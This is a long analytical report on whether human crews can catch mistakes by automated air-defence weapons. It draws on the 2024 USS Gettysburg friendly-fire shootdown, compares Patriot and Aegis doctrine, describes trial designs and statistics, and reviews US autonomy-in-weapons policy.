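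In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner and colleagues (2013) gave 18 airline pilots emergencies such as a stall or an engine failure. The pilots responded well when an emergency came the way it did in training, but worse and less consistently when it came unexpectedly. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, Landman and colleagues (2018) found that pilots who had varied, unpredictable practice did better in a later surprise test than pilots who had predictable practice. The pilots in both experiments already understood the aircraft well, so varied practice may help weapon crews less, particularly if they know little about how their system works.

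Even varied practice covers only the situations that scenario writers can imagine. Instructors can add to these by using records of real near misses and by asking people who know the weapon well to look for ways to deceive it. Training will still not help operators catch some faults, such as a false track that looks exactly like a missile on every display in the battery.

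## Crew and command procedures

A false track that looks like a missile on every display in one battery may look different on the displays of a radar aircraft overhead. A single operator under attack has little chance of finding that out, but a crew can assign someone to check.

A crew can also divide the work, so that one person follows a doubtful track while the others deal with the attack. A second person can challenge a decision before it takes effect. If the rules allow it, anyone who sees a mistake can stop the engagement from their own post without first persuading the person who ordered it.

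Catching a machine's mistake depends largely on people speaking up. Suppose that each of five crew members has a 40% chance of noticing a wrong engagement, but only half of those who notice tell anyone. The chance of at least one warning is then 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). If everyone who noticed spoke up, it would be 92% (1 − 0.6⁵). Doubling the crew to ten, with half of those who notice still staying silent, would raise it slightly less, to 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

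These figures assume that people notice failures independently, which is unlikely if they share a display. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews in a simulated flight task were as likely as people working alone to miss events the automation had not reported and to follow its wrong directions.

Letting anyone stop an engagement would also cancel some valid ones. If five crew members each wrongly object to 2% of valid engagements, independently of one another, at least one of them will object to nearly 10% (1 − 0.98⁵). That may be too many to cancel during a missile attack. A call from any post could instead hold fire on one track for a few seconds while a designated officer checks it.

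### The USS Gettysburg shootdown

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking ships there. One missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The other narrowly missed a second jet.

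The cruiser Gettysburg coordinated air defence for the carrier strike group (the carrier and its escort ships). The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Before the deployment, the Navy had cut a ten-day group exercise to two days because of a shortage of refuelling ships. A strike group official told investigators that the ships never had the chance to find out what didn't work and try something else.

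The cruiser's crew had two main electronic ways to recognise friendly aircraft: identification friend or foe (IFF) and Link 16, a radio network through which aircraft report their position and identity. Both had been unreliable for weeks. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigation's description of IFF data that were stale, missing or inconsistent with the shared radar picture. According to Air Force Times, Link 16 was down for about three hours on the evening of the shootdown, and the strike group had done almost nothing about the IFF failures.

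That evening the carrier's aircraft struck targets in Yemen. Gettysburg had taken no part in planning the strikes, and its watch team did not understand when the jets would leave and return. The Houthis fired back sooner than expected, so the strike group kept more jets in the air to defend against drones and missiles. The change surprised the cruiser's captain, who called his superiors to voice concern.

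Several things went wrong at about the time the jets came back. A helicopter was landing on the cruiser, so the crew had to reduce the coverage of the ship's main radar until shortly before the shots. The radar on an E-2D Hawkeye, which watches the sky for the group, was also malfunctioning. The watch changed in the combat information center, the room from which the crew fights the ship. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know IFF was faulty.

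The crew's screens showed the returning jets as "unknown". The crew believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the captain decided to fire. The published findings give no indication that the ship's Aegis combat system launched the missiles by itself. The case therefore shows people failing to catch an error while working with degraded equipment, rather than an autonomous weapon choosing the wrong target.

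Investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found that people throughout the chain of command had missed warning signs, kept quiet about concerns and relied too much on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, but this is hard to reconcile with its own list of malfunctions, or with the more than $55 million that the Navy has since spent correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

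### Five minutes without an order

The first sign of a mistake reached the admiral's staff at 11.25 p.m., when the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where a display had shown an enemy missile. Then somebody said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain, who was running the fight for the admiral, gave no order to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire.

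An immediate order would probably have come too late for the first jet. The cruiser fired both missiles between 11.25 and 11.26, leaving about a minute at most to prevent the second launch. Investigators still concluded that the admiral should have stopped the second launch, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). For the rest of the five minutes, the main danger was to other aircraft still in the air. The crew had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

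An order might not have been enough, because people on the cruiser ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The carrier and the cruiser also gave the pilots conflicting information. Even if somebody had noticed and judged correctly, the crew might have failed at the last of the four steps of an intervention.

Public accounts don't settle whether the cruiser's crew aborted the second missile. Associated Press' *Takeaways from the Navy's investigations into 4 mishaps during Houthi campaign* (2025) reports that the ship stopped it shortly before impact, and The Washington Times reports that it deactivated. But the jet's crew saw the missile's motor burn out before it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them and fell into the sea. If the cruiser's crew did abort it, that control worked, but barely in time.

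### Why nobody stopped the engagement

The US Navy expects sailors to give "forceful backup", which means speaking up, and stepping in if necessary, when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake. Investigators found that watchstanders (the people on duty) across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but did not give forceful backup, although the Navy had trained and certified them in it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists this failure among the causes, along with a lack of joint training and cohesion across the group.

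The finding could partly reflect hindsight, and the redactions make it hard for outsiders to check. It has some support in the report's reference to "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly. The jet that the cruiser shot down had been refuelling other aircraft, which The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* describes as relatively slow and predictable flying.

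A group can have enough information even when no one member has all of it. Some people knew that IFF was unreliable. Others knew that extra jets were still in the air, and the lawyer could see friendly tracks on a display. Somebody had to put these facts together and get them to the captain. Investigators wrote that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team was unable to help him regain it.

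Airline crews have had similar trouble. The US National Transportation Safety Board (1994), in *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers, 1978 through 1990*, examined 37 accidents and found that in 31 of them a crew member had failed to monitor or challenge someone else's error. Where records showed how long the pilots had flown together, 73% of the accidents happened on their first day as a crew. We can't tell how much the risk rose without knowing what share of all flights were flown by crews on their first day together. Still, people are probably slower to contradict a colleague whose habits they don't know, and the cruiser's crew had only seven days out of 45 to learn the strike group's habits.

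Adding people can make it less likely that anyone acts. In April 1994, two American fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The crew of an American radar aircraft responsible for controlling the airspace did not intervene. In *Friendly Fire*, Snook (2000) argues that the crew had divided responsibility so loosely that each controller could think the helicopters were someone else's job. A rule that lets anyone stop an engagement therefore also needs to assign the job of checking to one particular person.

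### How the Army organised Patriot and the Navy organised Aegis

The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis can both track aircraft and missiles, identify threats and fire at them without a person's approval. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a Georgetown University study, compares how the two services chose to use them.

| Function | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
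| Identifying tracks automatically | One automatic identification mode | Separate rules for querying IFF, assigning identities and removing false tracks |
| Proposing targets for a person to engage | Semi-automatic mode | "Auto SM" |
| Firing unless a person stops it | Automatic mode | "Auto-Special" |

An Aegis crew can switch on its three identification rules separately or together, and can limit automatic IFF queries to one area. This makes it easier to keep the parts of the automation that still work. Each rule can cause its own kind of mistake. For example, the rule that removes false tracks could hide a real object from the crew if someone set its criteria too broadly.

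The larger difference between Patriot and Aegis was in organisation. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and training emphasised drills. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors work to identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. Navy training material from 1991 warned that IFF might be malfunctioning and told crews to send as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that did not reply.

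Kahn and colleagues describe Patriot as organised with a bias towards the system and Aegis with a bias towards the human. The difference wasn't absolute, because in some of the 2003 Patriot accidents the battery was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong engagement. The Navy material instructed crews to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get the correct IFF response. On a ship with broken IFF, that rule could turn an equipment fault into a decision to fire. There is no evidence that Gettysburg's crew was following it in 2024.

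The comparison makes the Navy's approach look safer, but Kahn and colleagues do not claim that it prevents accidents. They cite the 1988 USS Vincennes shootdown, in which the crew was wrong even though Aegis was right. They published the study in November 2024, a month before the Gettysburg shootdown.

That shootdown weakens the case for the Navy's approach. The Navy kept the decision to fire with people and trained them to doubt their equipment, but investigators found that they still relied on it too much. A captain who makes every firing decision may do no better than automatic software if both use the same faulty identifications. Newer equipment did not solve the problem either, since Gettysburg had one of the most modern versions of Aegis in service.

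The Gettysburg shootdown shows that human approval and a sceptical doctrine are not enough by themselves to prevent friendly fire, but it doesn't show that the two approaches are equally risky. Gettysburg's crew lacked much of the joint practice that the Navy's approach needs, so this was a poor test of the approach at its best. According to investigators, the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, and this is the only case in the published accounts of a Navy ship shooting down a friendly aircraft during that campaign. But we can't compare error rates without knowing how many friendly aircraft these ships and the Patriot batteries of 2003 each had to identify.

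### Procedures for use near the envelope

When equipment has partly failed, a crew needs rules that it agreed before the attack. The following five address the failures at Gettysburg and in the earlier Patriot accidents:

| Procedure | Example |
|---|---|
| A known-fault list at every handover | "IFF unreliable since 9 p.m. Do not treat a missing reply as a sign of an enemy." |
| Agreed conditions for leaving automatic mode | If IFF fails while friendly aircraft are in the air, a person approves every shot except those at ballistic missiles |
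| Plain words for stopping | "Stop, track 27 is friendly", which the weapons operator repeats |
| Named authority to continue | One officer decides whether the crew may keep using the weapon with the fault, and decides again at each change of watch |
| A record of every override | The time, the track, the reason and what the track turned out to be |

A list of known faults is the procedure best supported by evidence. Suppose half of the unidentified contacts approaching a ship are friendly aircraft and half are enemy missiles, which never answer an IFF query. If working equipment gets a reply from 95% of friendly aircraft, a contact that does not reply has about a 5% chance of being friendly (0.05 / 1.05). If a fault has cut the reply rate to 40%, the chance is about 38% (0.6 / 1.6). A new watch that doesn't know about the fault would therefore underestimate the chance that a contact with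 no IFF reply is friendly.

Hospitals face a comparable problem when doctors change shifts. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014) reports that the rate of medical errors fell by 23% at nine hospitals after they introduced a structured handover, with a written summary and a step in which the incoming doctor repeats the main points. The study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, and the programme also included training, so the written summary alone may not account for the whole reduction. A weapon crew could easily adopt the idea, but someone has to keep the list of faults current. On Gettysburg, people knew about the faults but did not properly report them.

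It makes sense to agree beforehand on the conditions for leaving automatic mode, because a crew that loses its data link during an attack has little time to debate them. But the choice of conditions rests mostly on judgement, since no published experiment appears to show which faults, or how many, should trigger the change. A trigger that is too sensitive would remove automatic defence during a raid, when it is most useful. A change of mode also wouldn't have saved the Super Hornet, because a person was already making the decision. The rule should therefore also require a check, such as a radio call to the carrier before anyone fires at an unknown track.

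The evidence for using plain words comes from accidents. A listener has to remember what the Navy's code word for possible friendly fire, "Bittersweet", means, but would understand "Stop shooting at us" immediately. Even ordinary-sounding orders can mislead. In American air-defence terminology, "cease fire" lets missiles already in flight continue to their target, while "hold fire" means that the crew must also stop those missiles if it can. A frightened officer could easily choose the wrong one.

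Civil aviation adopted stricter radio language after two airliners collided on a runway in Tenerife in 1977, killing 583 people. One crew had said it was "at take-off", and the controller did not understand that the aircraft was already moving. Controllers and pilots now reserve the phrase "take-off" for giving or cancelling the actual clearance. A stop order should likewise use words that crews use for nothing else. The operator should repeat the order back, and the sender should assume that silence means nobody heard it.

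The recommendation to name one person who can authorise continued use also rests largely on judgement. In the Gettysburg case, the faults, the missed training and the incomplete planning built up separately. The admiral who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the strike group. An officer who had to sign for continued operation would have had a reason to consider these problems together. This rule can do harm if that officer is hard to reach, as happened in 2003, when the need for outside authorisation in effect put Patriot out of action. The officer therefore needs a named deputy, and the crew needs standing permission to defend itself against clear threats.

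A shared record of every override could reveal faults that look minor to each crew. After the shootdown, the Navy discovered that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, not only cruisers. More than 30 Navy surface ships had taken part in the fighting. If a fault misled each crew once a month, one crew might dismiss it as a nuisance, but the shared record would show about one case a day.

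Such a record works only if people fill it in honestly. A senior Navy official quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'* said accountability after the mishaps could include withdrawing a sailor's watch qualification until they requalified. This may be the right response to poor performance, but sailors who expect it after every mistake have a reason to leave near misses out of the log. The Navy would therefore need to separate honest reports from disciplinary cases. Whether override records reduce wrong engagements is unknown.

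### Whether such accidents are unavoidable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators can't readily see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so quickly that people have little chance to interrupt. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent.

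The Gettysburg incident involved both unexpected interactions and tight coupling. A helicopter landing is routine, but that night it reduced the radar's coverage while IFF was faulty and the radar aircraft was having trouble. The captain then fired two missiles in about a minute. Perrow also warned that extra safeguards add parts, which can interact in new ways. He saw a conflict in how to organise such systems, because unexpected interactions require people on the spot to improvise, while tight coupling requires them to follow central orders without delay. A crew with authority to stop from any post will sometimes conflict with a commander who has authority over the whole defence.

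Researchers who studied high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with very few serious accidents, were more hopeful. They did some of their best-known work on American aircraft carriers. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) described constant training, overlapping checks and a flight deck where even the most junior sailor had a duty to halt operations on seeing a danger. Sailors who did so in good faith were not punished if they were wrong. The Navy now calls a very similar practice forceful backup.

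However, the researchers chose organisations that were already performing well, so they could not show that these practices caused the good results. The comparison with air defence is also imperfect because air-defence crews have far less experience to learn from. Carrier crews launch and land aircraft many times a day and see at once whether they did it correctly, whereas an air-defence crew may go through a whole deployment without seeing a friendly aircraft labelled as a missile.

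In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan (1993) tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. He expected the record to favour the high-reliability view, but he found many near-accidents that supported Perrow. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile launched from Cuba. A test tape simulating such an attack was running when a satellite came over the horizon, and the operators confused the two. No accidental nuclear war followed, so the history also shows that safeguards can hold.

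Perrow's argument does not predict how often accidents will happen, which is the more useful question for armed forces. Suppose a friendly aircraft has four protections (IFF, a data link, a second radar and an attentive crew) and each fails 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, all four fail together about once in 160,000 cases (0.05⁴). Now suppose heavy fighting and worn equipment raise each failure rate to 50% on one night in 100. Each protection's average failure rate rises only to about 5.5%, but all four now fail together about once in 1,600 cases, a hundredfold increase in risk that a commander who looked only at the averages would miss.

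The Navy concluded that the Gettysburg shootdown was preventable, and its investigators named specific things people could have done differently. That supports the high-reliability view for this accident. But the missed training came from a shortage of ships and the demands of a war, and both will recur. Perrow is probably right that no procedure can eliminate the risk, but the missed handover and the unrepaired equipment show that a good deal of it was avoidable.

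His theory also suggests loosening the coupling, a remedy that doesn't depend on better vigilance. With IFF down, the strike group could have brought its jets home one or two at a time through an agreed corridor, with each pilot reporting by voice before entering it. The aircraft would have needed more fuel, and an enemy might have tried to send a missile down the same corridor. But the cruiser's crew would have had fewer unknown tracks to judge at once and more time for each.

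## Testing whether the backstop works

Bringing jets home one at a time through a corridor, improving the display, or lengthening the training course might help a crew catch more mistakes, but only a trial could show how many more. Published weapons tests usually concentrate on whether the weapon hits its target. Testers need a different kind of trial to find out whether the people watching the weapon would stop it from hitting the wrong target.

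### Designing the trial

Testers should draw crews at random from units about to deploy, because crews who helped to develop the weapon know its weaknesses too well. The equipment should also be in its usual condition. A trial on a cruiser with perfect identification equipment would have revealed little about how Gettysburg's crew would cope in December 2024.

Realistic watches make the trial long. Suppose testers want 300 faults and put one fault in half of the watches, so that crews can't count on seeing one. With 12-hour watches, they need 600 watches, or 7,200 hours. Putting in ten faults an hour would cut this to 30 hours, but the crew would stay alert throughout. A reasonable compromise is to run most of the trial in short sessions and include enough full-length watches to see whether crews catch fewer faults in them.

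Crews shouldn't know when a fault is coming or what it will be, and someone other than their instructors should choose it. Some faults should fall inside the weapon's envelope, such as an ordinary misclassification, and others outside it, such as a failing sensor under heavy jamming. Testers need to report the two groups separately, because a combined figure can hide poor results outside the envelope. If crews caught 90% of 180 faults inside the envelope and 20% of 20 outside it, the combined figure would be 83%.

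The trial also has to show what would have happened without the crew. In a simulator, testers can find out by rerunning each scenario with nobody at the controls. Otherwise they could give a crew too much credit for stopping an engagement when the software might have corrected itself, as Patriot probably would have done with the British Tornado.

### What to measure

In an invented trial, crews face 200 faults and 2,000 valid engagements. The results might look like this:

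| Measure | Software alone | Software with crews |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that somebody noticed | – | 150 of 200 |
| Faults that crews stopped in time | – | 115 of 200 |
| Valid engagements that crews wrongly stopped | – | 60 of 2,000 |
| Wrong engagements that crews started themselves | – | 4 |
| All wrong engagements | 160 | 74 |

Without a crew, the software corrected itself in 40 of the 200 cases. Crews stopped 25 of those 40, which prevented no wrong engagements. Of the 160 faults that would have led to a wrong engagement, they stopped 90 and missed 70. They also fired at four friendly aircraft that the software had identified correctly, the mistake the crew of the Vincennes made in 1988. Although crews stopped 115 faults in total, they reduced wrong engagements by only 86, from 160 to 74 (the 70 they missed plus the four they caused).

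To count the faults that somebody noticed, testers have to listen to recordings and question the crew soon afterwards, because a person may notice a problem and say nothing. Crews in this trial noticed 35 faults but did not stop them in time. Testers would want to know whether those crews were too slow, judged wrongly or had a control that failed.

The time to effective action runs from the first sign on any display until the weapon responds, not until the operator presses a button. Averages are misleading because faults that nobody stopped have no time to include. Suppose the median time for the 115 successful stops was 11 seconds. If testers count the other 85 faults as slower than any of these, the median for all 200 might be 17 seconds. Leaving out the failures would make the crews look six seconds faster.

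Testers then have to adjust the totals to the rates expected in service, where faults are much rarer than in the trial. If 1% of engagements would be wrong without a crew, then in every 1,000 engagements these crews would prevent about 6 wrong ones and block about 30 valid ones. The trial totals look far more favourable, with 86 wrong engagements prevented and 60 valid ones blocked.

Counting engagements also doesn't measure harm. A crew that stopped attacks on nine empty trucks but failed to stop one on an airliner would score 90% and still have failed badly. Testers should therefore estimate how many people each wrong engagement would have killed, and how many would have died because the crew blocked a valid one.

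### How many trials are enough

Suppose that crews catch every fault in a trial. Their true miss rate may still be above zero, because they may have been lucky. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

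When a test produces no misses, testers can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 3 divided by the number of trials, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 30 trials without a miss, that upper bound is about 10%, and after 300 it is about 1%. A single miss in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%, and testers would then need about 474 trials in total, with no further misses, to bring it back to 1%.

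Testers also have to report every series they run. If crews miss 1% of faults, a series of 300 faults has about a 5% chance of being clean, meaning that the crews miss none. Testers who started again after each failure without retraining anyone would have an even chance of a clean series within 14 attempts.

The rule assumes that each trial is a fresh piece of evidence, but trials with the same crew resemble one another. A crew that checks labels carefully will tend to do so every time. The intraclass correlation, *r*, measures how closely results within a crew resemble each other, from 0 for no more than chance to 1 for identical results. If each crew does *m* trials, the effective number of independent trials is:

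effective number = total / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Ten crews that do 30 trials each produce 300 in total. With a correlation of 0.1, these are worth only 300 / 3.9, or about 77 independent trials, and the bound rises from 1% to about 4%. Recruiting more crews lowers the bound much faster than testing the same ones for longer:

| Crews | Trials per crew | Total | Effective number | Upper bound on miss rate |
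|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 77 | 3.9% |
| 10 | 300 | 3,000 | 97 | 3.1% |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 250 | 1.2% |

With ten crews and this correlation, the effective number cannot exceed 100, so the bound stays above 3% however long the trial lasts. A trial without misses also gives no information about the correlation, because every crew has the same result, so testers have to take the figure from earlier trials or make a cautious guess.

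The faults need to vary for the same reason. If all 300 trials repeated the same five faults, the result would be good evidence only about those five. Even a varied set leaves many combinations of conditions untested.

Crews will probably miss many faults, as the trained sonar personnel did even when rested. If crews miss 30 of 100 independent faults, the true miss rate is probably between 22% and 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new display reduces misses from 40% to 30%, testers would need about 356 independent faults per display. If each crew did ten trials, with the same correlation of 0.1, they would need nearly 680 per display.

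Whether a bound of 4% is good enough depends on how often the machine makes dangerous mistakes. If the software makes one in 1 engagement in 1,000 and the crew misses no more than 4% of those mistakes, at most about 1 engagement in 25,000 goes wrong. But if the software makes one in 1 engagement in 5 outside its envelope, the same crew could miss a dangerous mistake in 1 engagement in 125.

### From the simulator to combat

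Crews are alert in a trial, as they are in a training battle, and nobody dies if they mistakenly hold fire. In combat, they may be exhausted or frightened. A real enemy also learns from each attack, while a simulated one usually does only what its programmers thought of. Most of these differences probably make crews look better in trials than they would be in war, although some crews may be more careful when the danger is real.

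Airport security partly solves this problem with software called threat image projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage. Supervisors record how often screeners find them during ordinary work. An air-defence unit could insert false tracks in the same way, but a mistake would be much more dangerous. In 1962, radar operators in New Jersey mistook a test tape for a real attack. Testers would therefore need a physical lock on the launchers, and another battery would have to cover the area.

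Software updates create another problem, because a trial applies only to the version the crews used. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, points out that armed forces buy hardware to last decades but may need to update its software within days or hours. A trial that takes six months can't keep up with monthly updates. Testers could repeat a small, fixed set of faults after each update and save the full trial for larger changes. This would catch some new problems, though developers might gradually tune the software to the fixed set.

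### What incident records add

Records from real operations show the effects of fatigue, worn equipment and faults that no tester imagined. Accidents are too rare to show whether a backstop is improving. If a force had one friendly-fire shootdown last year, it could easily have none or three this year by chance. Near misses, in which a crew or luck prevented the harm, are more common, and a fall from 50 to 25 would be hard to explain by chance.

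A fall in reported near misses could mean that crews have stopped reporting them. One way to check is to compare crew reports with recorded data. Suppose that crews report 40 near misses in a year and engineers who review the data find 60, of which 20 are on both lists. The engineers found half of the incidents the crews reported. If they also found half of all incidents, there were about 120 (40 × 60 / 20), although the two lists contain only 80. The estimate will be too low if both sources tend to miss the same incidents.

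This requires working recorders, which the Patriot battalion apparently lacked in 2003. It also requires a count of uneventful engagements and of friendly aircraft that the weapon identified correctly, because ten near misses among 1,000 aircraft is a far higher rate than ten among a million.

Some weapons programmes may not collect such records. In October 2026 GAO, the congressional watchdog that investigated the failure at Dhahran, published a survey of ten officials involved in ten military AI projects. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Pentagon has more than 300 such projects and some of the ten were at an early stage, so we can't tell from the survey how common the problem is. The office that helps teach the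 Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February.

### The few published trials

Very few published experiments have tested people who can overrule a weapon or choose its targets against a machine's advice. In *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, 2002), participants managed simulated unmanned aircraft by hand, by approving each action the software proposed, or by letting the software act unless they stopped it. They performed clearly better when they approved each action than under either of the other arrangements. The last two arrangements are close to Patriot's two modes, but the participants weren't weapon crews on a long watch.

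In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 participants decide which units should attack which targets. When the software was fairly reliable, its mistakes reduced participants' accuracy more if it recommended a decision than if it only organised the information. The researchers advised designers to let users inspect the raw data if the software might be wrong. Eighteen people are enough to reveal a large difference between designs, but not to estimate how often a crew would fail. The 2004 Tomahawk experiment tested how many missiles a person could redirect in flight rather than how many machine mistakes they caught.

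The most relevant evidence comes from the Army's own tests of Patriot with real crews. Hawley reported in 2017 that crews still made mistakes like those of 2003 when these tests departed from the script. This suggests that good results in a scripted test are weak evidence that the backstop works, since a crew can do well by performing the expected steps. Hawley doesn't give the number of faults or mistakes, so we can't calculate a miss rate. The Army had improved its training by then, but without earlier figures we can't tell how much that helped.

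No published trial appears to combine ordinary crews, full-length watches, unannounced faults and a comparison run with nobody at the controls, though armed forces may have run one in secret. Sofia and colleagues propose a programme for adapting civilian software engineering to defence, with validation scheduled for 2029 to 2030 using human-machine teams under realistic conditions.

### What the American directive requires

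The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) contains many elements of such a trial. It requires realistic testing against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The armed services must certify that they have trained the operators and periodically review whether operators and commanders understand the weapon's limits. The controls must be easy for a trained operator to understand, give clear feedback on the weapon's status, and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

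For some weapons, three senior officials must give approval before formal development and again before fielding. At the second review, they must verify that tests have shown that the controls and training let people exercise appropriate judgement. They also check that somebody will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly after discovering a fault.

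To directly test the rule that a weapon must stop or ask the operator when it can't stay within its limits, testers can make a limit impossible to meet. If the weapon asks, the test also has to measure whether the operator can answer correctly in time. A question that arrives three seconds before the last safe moment may satisfy the wording of the rule without giving the operator a real choice.

The directive doesn't state how many faults a crew must catch or how many trials would provide "sufficient confidence". Instead, a senior official oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. One number wouldn't suit every weapon, because the harm from a mistake varies so much. But without a published threshold for each weapon, outsiders can't tell whether officials approved a weapon after 30 trials or 3,000.

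The weapons that depend most on a backstop are also exempt from the senior review. The exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or saturation attacks by missiles and other equipment, as Patriot and Aegis do. These weapons must still go through ordinary testing and approval, but the three officials don't have to verify the result.

A weapon needs a new senior review after substantial changes, which include changes to its algorithms and to the countermeasures expected from an enemy, but not changes to its crew. If an army halved a crew or doubled its watches, the backstop could become much weaker without a new review.

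Section 1061 of the U.S. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any waiver of the senior review. The notice must include the reasons for the waiver, its expected duration and a description of the weapon. Congress may therefore learn of a waiver only after the weapon is in use.

### The order to revise it

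On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. The deadline passed on 3 September, but in early December the 2023 text still appeared to be the latest public version. The Pentagon could have revised the directive without announcing it, since it didn't announce its new targeting principles in April.

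A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, objected to the short deadline. In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that a country hosting American forces might restrict their bases or flights after an accident, which would give an enemy a reason to cause one by deceiving a hastily fielded weapon. If he is right, testers need to try faults that an enemy would cause for political effect as well as those that would help it win a battle.

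Small Wars Journal (2026) speculates that the update may relax the rules for non-lethal or lower-risk weapons while keeping a human in the loop for lethal ones. However, the 2023 directive does not require a human in the loop, only the broader standard of appropriate human judgement.

The argument for fielding weapons quickly is that soldiers can die while they wait for them. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to consider the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone systems. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that his memo allows temporary or conditional approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. It also states that delivering a system isn't a success unless people have the training and permissions to use it lawfully and safely.

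A rough calculation can show when a trial is worth the delay. Suppose a new anti-drone gun would save two lives a month and a trial takes six months, so 12 people would die because of the delay. Suppose also that a hidden fault would kill 36 people over the gun's service life unless the trial revealed it. The trial then saves lives on average if the chance of such a fault is above one in three. Temporary approval could prevent some of the deaths from the delay, for example by letting crews use the gun at remote sites with no friendly aircraft while the trial continues.

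Hegseth's memo also bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. The rule avoids wasted work on questions such as whether a battery might catch fire. It is less suitable for reviewing the backstop, which depends on the local crew and traffic as well as the equipment.

It is unclear how much the 2023 directive delays weapons projects. According to Breaking Defense, advocates and experts said the 2023 version clarified the process without imposing major new limits, and the Pentagon said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. The prospect of a review may still have discouraged some projects. DefenseScoop notes that the Pentagon discloses little about how it applies the policy, which makes both the benefits and the delays hard to judge.

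The Pentagon is building a command for autonomous warfare that it wants to begin operating by October 2027. Its leaders wrote that they would use "competitions, exercises and combat performance" to decide which systems to expand, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports. These could test the backstop well if the judges penalise wrong engagements, but if the judges count only destroyed targets, a weapon that fires at everything could win. Combat also gives weak evidence about rare mistakes. A weapon that has fired 100 times without a known error could still be wrong about 3% of the time, even if somebody checked every target.

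*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a 30 November memo set a deadline of 4 December for instructing the services on career fields for robotics. If this leads to longer postings, fewer operators could leave soon after they become proficient.

### What Congress might add

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would put the existing review into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that under the bill, people would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would have to keep a record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These records could supply much of the missing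 evidence about how weapons and crews perform outside simulators.

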